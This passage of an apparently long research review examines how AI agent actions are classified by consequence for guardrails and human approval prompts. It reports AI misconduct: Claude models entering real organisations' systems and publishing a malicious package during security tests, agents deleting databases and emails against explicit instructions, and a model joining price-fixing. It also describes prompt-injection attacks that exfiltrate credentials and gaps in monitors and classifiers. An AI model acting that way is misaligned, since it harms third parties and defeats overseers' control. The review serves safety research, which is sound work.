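HIGH actions, however, do seem harder to recognise in the unseen domains, where the larger untrained models found 8 to 13 percentage points fewer of them. That could explain between a third and a little over half of the trained model's 23-point drop, and the rest is probably failed transfer. This estimate is rough because the models differ in many ways. The untrained version of the same small model is the closest comparison. It showed no drop, but it found so few HIGH actions in any domain that this result isn't conclusive.

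Most of what the model learned carried over to the unseen domains. Training raised the share of HIGH actions it found there from 22.3% to 66.8%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one on unseen websites. The gain may have been smaller because serious actions on shopping and travel websites often involve payments or bookings, whereas on social media they more often involve an audience.

### Mistaking "Checkout" for a purchase

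Zheng and colleagues describe two errors that models made repeatedly, both of which rated actions as more consequential than they were. One was treating a harmless intermediate step as if it were the whole task. For example, an agent filling in a US passport application ticks a box to acknowledge the privacy terms. The application is a serious legal matter, but nothing happens until someone submits it. The correct label was SAFE, but the model chose LOW. In other cases, models labelled such steps HIGH.

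The other error was judging a button by its name. A model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH because it seemed to complete a purchase. On that website, it only opened the next page of a booking, and the user could still go back.

Models can't avoid this error by learning a general rule about buttons, because the same kind of button works differently from one screen to the next. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Dropbox. Pressing "Delete link" opens a box that asks for confirmation, but pressing "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file at once. A guardrail, a model that checks an agent's actions before they run, would be right to wait for the confirmation box in the first case, but if it waited for one in the second, the file would already be shared. A person who had never used Dropbox could make the same mistake.

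*MobileGrail* deals with this by accepting either answer. If an agent is about to delete a link without permission, the guardrail loses no marks for stopping it at the first button, even though the deletion would happen only at the second. The guardrail still loses marks for stopping ordinary steps in a permitted task. This scoring tolerates some early warnings to avoid late ones, which is sensible for a guardrail. It also implies that the correct label sometimes can't be worked out from the screen.

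### When does an action become unsafe?

Two datasets can label the same tap differently without any annotator making a mistake, because they define their labels differently. *MobileGrail* calls an action unsafe only if its own effect goes beyond what the user authorised or breaks a safety policy. MobileRisk, an older phone dataset, instead marks the step at which a risk begins. To check each action's effect, *MobileGrail* uses 32 phone apps, built or adapted so that researchers could inspect the stored data after every tap.

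The labeled step can come well before the step that makes the change. In one MobileRisk recording, a user asks an agent to clear a phone's cache. The "destructive" label is on step 7, where the agent displays all the items, but the agent doesn't confirm the removal until step 28. In another, the agent removes a screen lock. The label is on step 8, where the agent goes back from the settings page, and the agent confirms the removal at step 13. MobileRisk's labels are reasonable as early signs of danger, but a host that blocked the labeled steps would be blocking the display of a list and a return from a settings page, rather than the removals themselves.

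A third phone dataset, described in *CORA* (2026), uses a different rule, under which a step is harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome. Its annotators can't see what happened next, whereas WebGuard's could. Training one model on these datasets combined would teach it conflicting boundaries between labels.

Definitions also seem to affect models' scores. With *MobileGrail*'s detailed instructions, the model Kimi-K2.6 caught 87.2% of the harmful steps in phone apps and interrupted 8.1% of the harmless tasks. Inside OS-Sentinel, a guardrail that looks for signs of risk, the same model caught 39.3% of the harmful steps and interrupted 57.1% of the harmless tasks. The two systems differ in other ways, and the test used *MobileGrail*'s definition of "unsafe", which put OS-Sentinel at a disadvantage. Still, such a large gap with the same model suggests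 that a label's definition can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of models from 2026 on either WebGuard or the phone recordings. Later datasets are similar, but they were built to answer different questions.

In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), people labeled 324 actions on desktop computers as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it causes or enables a serious side effect that the task doesn't require. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's labels matched the human labels 79.9% of the time, GPT-5.1's 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60.2%. Stronger models have since overtaken all three.

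The average combines very different results from familiar and altered environments. Gemini labeled all 49 steps from ordinary tasks correctly, but the correct label was always "allowed". In the tasks behind another 58 steps, the researchers had changed the environment but not the instructions. For example, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should keep. Gemini was right on half of these steps, and no model scored above 57%. The instructions and buttons looked normal, and the right label depended on what else was stored in the environment.

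*MobileGrail* reports more encouraging results. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 95.5% of the harmful steps in the paper's phone apps, but it had rules for particular apps and many worked examples, so this doesn't show that it could have labelled an unfamiliar app unaided. A much smaller model, trained to work without those rules, caught 76.7% of harmful steps in apps it had trained on and 76.0% in apps it hadn't.

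That is almost no loss, whereas the WebGuard model lost 23 points in new domains. But the unfamiliar apps came from the same team and the same automated process as the familiar ones, so the two sets probably had more in common than a shopping website and a social network do. Judging whether an action matches the user's request may also be easier in a new app than judging how serious the action is.

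### Moving labels between kinds of environment

There also appears to be no published test that applies one set of consequence labels to websites, phones, code and physical machines. Such a test would need the same definitions throughout, people to label the actions in each setting, and models trained in one setting and tested in the others.

The closest evidence comes from one laboratory's taxonomy for general tool use, which it later adapted to two other settings. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) applies it to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works across a user's accounts, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The adapted versions keep the taxonomy's three main dimensions: where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. Both settings needed new categories within those dimensions, such as acting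 on an instruction when it's unclear who sent it, for OpenClaw, and making destructive changes to the workspace, for Codex.

The harm categories held up best. They needed one new type for the assistant, covering compliance, legal and audit problems, and none for the coding agent. This makes sense, because losing money or private data is much the same harm whichever tool causes it.

Some categories kept their names but changed in scope. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory, "unauthorised disclosure" for a coding agent includes passwords in files and logs as well as things said in conversation. *AgentDoG 1.5* argues that a separate taxonomy for each setting would make results impossible to compare, while a single fixed list would force new risks into misleading categories. That is a good argument for a shared outline, but someone has to revise the details for each new setting.

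Yang and colleagues then asked the same models to judge complete recordings of agents at work as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Correct: assistant | Correct: coding | Unsafe runs found: assistant | Unsafe runs found: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 87.2% | 82.2% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.6% | 68.2% | 76.4% | 39.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4% | 64.6% | 60.0% | 34.0% |

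AgentDoG, the laboratory's own guardrail, found almost the same share of unsafe runs in both settings, while two of the others found a far smaller share in coding. Unlike WebGuard's comparison, this one can't show whether those two failed to transfer or the coding runs were harder to judge, because no model was trained on one setting and tested on the other under matched conditions. The guardrails also judged whole runs, so their verdicts don't show which label each action deserved.

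Scores can fall sharply even when the question stays the same. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, GPT-5.4 judged 93.3% of runs correctly on R-Judge, a test of agent safety, and 73.7% on another test, ATBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 97.3% to 75.5%. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan found a similar gap for a guardrail called DeAction. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had scored 84% on the dataset its developers released with it, but only 58% on OSGuard. Part of that fall comes from OSGuard having three labels instead of two.

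Safe behaviour can, however, transfer between tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trained agents to resist harmful requests spread over several turns, using only file tools, and then tested them with eight unfamiliar sets of tools. Attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time against the original agents and at most 6.8% of the time after training. But an agent can learn to refuse a suspicious sequence of requests without being able to say whether a particular action is reversible or how much harm it would do.

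There are two practical reasons to expect consequence labels to transfer less easily. First, environments differ in how easily actions can be undone. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that apps with buttons and menus often provide confirmation boxes and an undo function, while a command typed into a terminal can delete a folder immediately. A model that learned from apps that "delete" is usually recoverable would underestimate the command's risk. Second, researchers tend to design labels for one setting at a time. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which tests predictions about web actions, says that its five families of risk are specific to its benchmark and aren't a universal taxonomy even for the web. *EMBGuard* (2026) labels the actions of robots and other embodied agents by type of risk and by hazard, a scheme with no obvious equivalent for a calendar invitation.

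The transfer problem also arises in physical settings. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether models could tell from camera images that a simulated robot had reached a state it couldn't recover from. Qwen2-VL, an older model that reads images, could hardly do this when asked directly. A small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the images did well, so the representation contained the relevant information. But such classifiers failed when the robot switched to a different kind of manipulation, because an irreversible mistake looks different in each kind.

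## Which actions get misclassified?

A person or model can mislabel an action because they lack a single fact, such as who will receive a message or whether a database is live. The missing fact can usually be identified afterwards. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that the label was wrong. In several well-documented accidents, the agent already had instructions not to do what it did, and a better label would not have helped.

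### Harmless tools that leak data together

Reading private data changes nothing, so schemes based on change give it a mild class, as AWS and MCP do for stored passwords. The harm depends on where the data can go next. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
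- a way to send information out.

The combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. An attacker can email an agent and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages. If the agent complies, it reads one email, finds another and forwards it, all of which are normal calls for an email assistant.

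Willison also describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page made to look like an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The instructions led Gemini, the model inside Antigravity, to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and leak them by opening a malicious site in a browser. Many schemes would label opening a web page as a read. To label it correctly, a host needs a record of what the agent has already read in the session.

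| Already read in this session | What opening a web page could do |
|---|---|
| Nothing private, nothing from strangers | Expose the agent to malicious instructions |
| Only content from strangers | Carry out an attacker's instructions, with no private data to leak yet |
| Only private data | Leak data by mistake, or expose the agent to instructions to leak it |
| Both | Send private data to an attacker |

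On the Model Context Protocol blog, Hungerford and colleagues assess risk for the whole session instead of for each server, because users often combine tools from several servers. They cite a demonstrated attack that needed only a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. They also quote a proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out, and to stop an agent from doing all three in one session. Waghmare and Sufi's session tracking is based on a similar idea.

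The rule is harder to apply when one tool meets several of its conditions. An inbox is private, and anyone can write to it, so an email agent meets two of the three conditions as soon as it opens a stranger's message. A strict host would then pause before every reply. GitHub's MCP server met all three because it could read private code, read public issues that an attacker could file, and publish what it found.

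### Tools that can do almost anything

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, is one tool that can either list a folder or delete a company's servers. Labelling each command separately helps, but a label based on the wording can miss what the command does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews calls by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and tries to judge their effects. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents, and it treats several commands joined together as one action. A filter that only looked for the word "delete" could miss a harmful action in either form.

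Even the full text of a command may not be enough to classify it. Programmers use "git push" to upload code, which is routine if the destination is the team's private repository and a leak if it's a public one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case from inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

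Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the environment. It now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. It also checks what unsaved changes exist before a command that could discard them, because the command does no damage if there are none. These additions work for code repositories, where software can look up the answer. Elsewhere the facts may be missing, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when it lacks enough context about the user's environment.

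A mouse click gives a classifier even less information, since its arguments are just a position on the screen. The classifier also needs to know what is at that position and what clicking it does. The text on a button can mislead, as WebGuard's mislabelled "Checkout" button shows.

### Messages that commit someone

An email can place an order, promise a refund or give notice on a lease, but the mail server performs the same operation for all three. Deleting the message doesn't cancel the commitment, and the sender may owe money even if the recipient hasn't acted on it.

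*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, mentions an example from a simulated business. Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, but competitors can do it with a few ordinary-looking messages. A host that labelled those messages "external communication" would have missed the price-fixing, but the model had the relevant knowledge and went ahead anyway.

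To label such a message, a host must determine what the message commits the sender to and whether the agent has authority to make that commitment. The financial classes described earlier separate regulatory filings from other messages to outsiders, but they put a promise to waive a customer's debt in the same class as a greeting. A company could have the agent make offers only through a form with fields for the amount and the terms, which a host can check more easily than free text.

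### Mistaking real systems for a test

The most serious published errors about an environment come from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four models entered real organisations' systems, in seven runs altogether.

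Breaking into a computer is harmless in a sealed exercise and usually a crime outside one, so the right label depended almost entirely on the environment. The people running the tests had mislabelled this action before any model did, and they hadn't specified which systems were off limits. The models then made different mistakes.

| Model | What it misjudged | How it explained the real systems |
|---|---|---|
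| Claude Mythos 5 | Whether they were real | Parts of an elaborate simulation |
| Internal research model | Whether they were real, and whose they were | A copy of the internet, with targets meant for other competitors |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whether it had permission | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Whose they were | Machines set up for the exercise |

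Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and that the data belonged to real users. It assumed the company was a permitted target because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that classification for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning, but part of it may exist because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the false assurance that there was no internet access.

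Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, which is a better test of whether a correct label would have made a difference. For Opus 4.7, the missing fact was about permission:

| Evidence added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
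| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

Mythos 5 responded differently. When clearer signs of a real environment appeared just before it settled on publishing a malicious package to a public software repository, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It gave up the original plan only when the results included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

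Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", according to Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It therefore classified the action correctly for a real environment but held, or at least stated, a false belief about which environment it was in. The replays suggest that weakening that belief wouldn't have been enough to stop it.

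In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real systems as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. Anthropic had also been somewhat encouraged in July that the research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

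Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A hidden internet connection therefore can't explain every incident of this sort.

Anthropic thinks a clear written list of permitted systems would probably have prevented much of this. A host could also test for an internet connection itself instead of relying on the prompt or the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see what the agent writes about its own actions, so the agent's descriptions can't make its label milder. Anthropic's tests indicate that the classifier would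 have blocked two of the three incidents first reported.

### Two deleted databases and an inbox

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his alexeyondata newsletter. He managed his systems with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from an existing platform for online courses, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

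Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create new ones. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which added the live course platform to Terraform's list. The agent then ran "terraform destroy", saying that this would be a cleaner way to remove what Terraform had created.

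The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but the file's absence had only led to duplicates. The live platform was not in danger until the file came back.

Grigorev watched the agent choose the command and let it run because he thought it would destroy only the duplicates. The command hadn't been mislabelled, but he was wrong about its target. A list of what it was about to delete would have shown him the mistake, just as the earlier list had shown the duplicates. He also thought the deletion would be easier to reverse than it was, because he didn't expect the backups to disappear with the database. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

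*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent in the PocketOS case had instructions prohibiting destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent deleted the volume anyway. According to TechSpot's summary, it explained that it had guessed which environment the deletion would affect and hadn't checked. If so, the agent misjudged the environment as well as breaking a rule. But it wrote this explanation afterwards, and Anthropic found in its own incidents that when a model was asked to explain its actions, its answers changed with the wording of the question.

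People had misjudged the risk too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the company would never have stored the access token if it had known that a token created for routine work on web domains could also delete live data. Railway's documentation did warn that the deletion was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee quoted this warning to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April 2026.

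The third case involves Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. On her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it because the commands she sent from her phone had no effect. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempted deletion, although Yue's own post describes a deletion in progress.

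Yue thinks that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and that compaction removed her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* contrasts this inbox with the earlier, smaller "toy" inbox. If she is right, the class of the action didn't matter, because her instruction had covered every change. The host needed to store the approval rule outside the conversation and enforce it there.

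Instructions can also become less effective while they are still in the conversation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the permitted systems immediately before the model's next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

An earlier deletion fits the same pattern. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit had wiped a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on all changes to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

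In all four cases, the people involved already knew that deletion was dangerous or had told the agent not to make changes without approval. The agent misunderstood the target, disobeyed the rule, or both. These cases may not be typical, because a missing database is easier to notice than a subtler error. When Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, the two it could reach hadn't detected anything.

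### Small steps, delayed effects and missing checks

A step that looks trivial can determine how much damage a later one does. When Grigorev's agent swapped the state files, it overwrote one small file on a laptop and changed nothing in the cloud. Labeling the swap "reversible" would have been reasonable, but it caused a later cleanup command to delete the company's live platform. A host could have caught this only if it had tracked which later commands would read the file.

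Publishing the malicious package also only added a file to a public repository at first. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new software. Mythos 5 hadn't chosen that system as a target, but then used credentials that leaked from it. To label the upload correctly, a host would have had to consider everyone who might install the package, including organisations the agent knew nothing about.

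Routine actions can also affect third parties. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asks Claude Code to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent finds the job with the closest name and tries to delete it, but the job could belong to a colleague. The command is the same either way, so classifying it correctly requires knowing who owns the job.

Labels can also miss harm that comes from repeating a routine action. Stopping one process on one machine is routine, but in a long session at Anthropic, Claude attempted to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier blocked the commands. A host can count how many things a single command would affect before running it, but it needs a running total to catch harm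 spread over many calls. Without one, a rule that lets an agent issue any refund below $100 would also let it issue a thousand refunds of $5.

Failures to act are the hardest to classify because there may be no call to label. An agent that skips a check or never sends an urgent warning doesn't trigger an approval prompt. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings negligent as well as biased, because the model never systematically tested whether they were real. Opus 4.7 questioned who owned its target, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked it who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

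An agent that skips checks can also be wrong about what it has done. The AI Incident Database records a case from July 2025 in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, hallucinated a series of file operations and lost a product manager's files. Listing the folder's contents after each operation could have exposed the error. A host could account for missing checks by putting a deletion in a more serious class unless the agent has just looked up what it is about to delete and who owns it.

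Sometimes an agent needs a way to stop a task it can't complete. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do that didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and entered other people's systems between attempts. When Anthropic gave the research model an approved way to end an impossible task, the model used it within four turns in every replay that began when its target went offline.

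### Labels that are too severe

A classifier that lacks information can also be too cautious. MCP's defaults are deliberately overcautious, and WebGuard's models were overcautious when they treated harmless intermediate steps as final ones. Claude Code's classifier starts with a quick check that leans towards blocking, then examines the flagged actions more carefully.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed |
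|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless calls, the second check reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40. It also misses a larger share of dangerous calls, although that share was measured on only 52 of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

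When the classifier couldn't see the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous calls but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. So a classifier often needs to see the request to correct an overly severe label.

Needlessly blocking an action does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the job, but needlessly asking a person for approval uses up their attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that wouldn't obviously explain the decline.

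People also respond to excessive prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any script in a common programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A scheme that labels too many commands as dangerous can therefore lead users to let all commands run without approval.

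## Do consequence labels improve approval decisions?

People tire of frequent prompts, so a label helps only if it leads to a better decision than an ordinary prompt would. The evidence that labels do this is weak. People and models can label many tools by consequence fairly accurately, but in an August 2026 experiment, people who set rules by consequence let through more unrequested actions than people who decided on each action separately. Most hosts that connect agents to MCP tools also don't use the labels.

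### Labelling tools by consequence

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested both the labels and the rules that depend on them. Three people each labelled 120 MCP tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They saw only a tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and recorded:

- what the tool can do, such as read, delete, send or spend, with several answers allowed
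- whether it handles sensitive data, such as health or financial records
- whether it affects only the user's own environment, or also other people, money or the physical world.

Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for what the tool can do and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the other two. In the phone study described earlier, pairs of annotators gave the same answer on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the MCP task was probably easier, because deciding whether a tool can delete things takes less judgement than deciding whether a user could undo the deletion. The annotators didn't run the tools or read their code, so a misleading description could have led all three to the same wrong label.

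A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then labelled the tools using the same definitions. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 tools and tested it on the other 100. The model chose the same main action as the annotators for 90% of the tools, but exactly the same set of actions for only 69%. The lower figure matters because a rule against deletion would not cover a tool that can both read and delete files if the model labelled it only "read". When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, its action labels changed between runs for five of them, but they never changed for ten clear tools.

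Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see what effect these errors would have. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% of the tools they should have let through. Referring the labels the model was least confident about to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

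### What the errors would mean for 1,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, and the user has forbidden a category that covers 50 of them. If the error rates for tools also held for calls, the results would be:

| | "Never" rule alone | Uncertain labels go to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that pass unseen, out of 50 | 7 | 5 or 6 |
| Permitted calls stopped or interrupted, out of 950 | 38 | 66 or 67 |

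The rule alone would stop 81 calls, 43 of them correctly, so nearly half of its stops would be mistakes. Referring uncertain labels to the user would catch one or two more forbidden calls but add nearly 30 interruptions, and the user might approve the forbidden calls anyway. For rarer categories, a larger share of the stops would be mistakes. If only 8 of the 1,000 calls were forbidden, about the share that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample, the rule would stop about 7 calls correctly and 40 wrongly.

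A real session would be less even than this, because each tool has one label that applies to all its calls. If the agent made all 50 forbidden calls with one tool, either all would pass or none would. The test set also contained more difficult tools than usual, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use, but they don't account for differences between calls to the same tool.

### Standing rules and a simulated day

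In the experiment, 113 people in the US who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied each action. In the second group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan had matched the actions to the categories by hand, so a model's labelling errors couldn't affect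 the results.

| | Decide every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model-screened group was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group. Some people joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, but excluding them widened the gap with case-by-case approval slightly, to 25 points.

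People rarely used the rules to settle anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 unrequested actions in total, seven for each person:

| Rule that applied | Went ahead | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 0 | 31 |

When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, people with standing rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same seven actions among people who decided every action. Some of this difference may come from who saw the prompts, since the people who most disliked an action could have ruled it out in advance. It can't explain all of it, because 60% of the unrequested actions in the rules group went ahead even when the total includes those stopped by "never" rules. People may also have read the prompts less carefully once they had set rules, but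 the experiment can't show this.

### Were the labels or the prompts at fault?

The "never" rules stopped every action they covered. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so the failures occurred mostly at the approval prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against consequence labels, but good evidence that "ask" isn't a safe middle option.

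One weakness of the categories was that they described what an action does but not whether the user wanted it. The airport ride and the lounge pass both cost money, so a rule against spending would have blocked both. The "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. This might explain why people chose "ask" for spending, but it doesn't explain their choices about private information. Neither of the actions in that category was requested, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known in advance what the assistant would try to read.

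Some approvals of unrequested actions were probably reasonable, because an action counted as unrequested whenever the day's tasks didn't need it, even if the person welcomed it. All 31 people whose rules made the assistant ask before phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes. Approving the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, as 17 of 29 people did, is harder to defend. People also approved 24 of 56 actions after answering "never" to a similar example before the day began. They may have been less careful than usual because no real money or messages were at stake, or they may have changed their minds.

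Narrower rules might make people more willing to decide in advance. Yan suggests letting a user who keeps approving messages to one person turn those approvals into a rule for that recipient only. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a similar idea with 16 people, using a system that reuses an approval only within stated limits on a tool and its arguments. Participants granted limited permissions in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% in an ordinary interface, and 41.9% of calls then ran without a new prompt. People were willing to use narrower rules, but these figures don't show whether the rules they chose were safe.

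### Putting the consequence in the prompt

All three groups in the simulated day saw the same short description of each action, so the experiment couldn't show whether a better prompt would help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each reviewed 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send "report.csv", which looks fine, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices.

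Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

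Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the effect is uncertain with only 20 people per group. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People in each of the last two groups approved 7 of 30 such requests.

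The statement was also far more specific than an impact class. In the auditor example, it said that the agent had made the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it. A label such as "external communication" would have left out the attachment's source, which was the important fact. The study therefore supports describing what a particular call will do, but it didn't test whether showing the call's class would help.

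Uninformative prompts also appear in real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without seeing what it would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever that script contains. Separately, automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 reports. Accident reports can't show how often people approve such commands without harm.

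*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that their approval decisions depended on an action's consequences, but also on whether the action fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. The paper recommends making reversibility clearer and separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. People do seem to reject more when they have more to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts, although a user might reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

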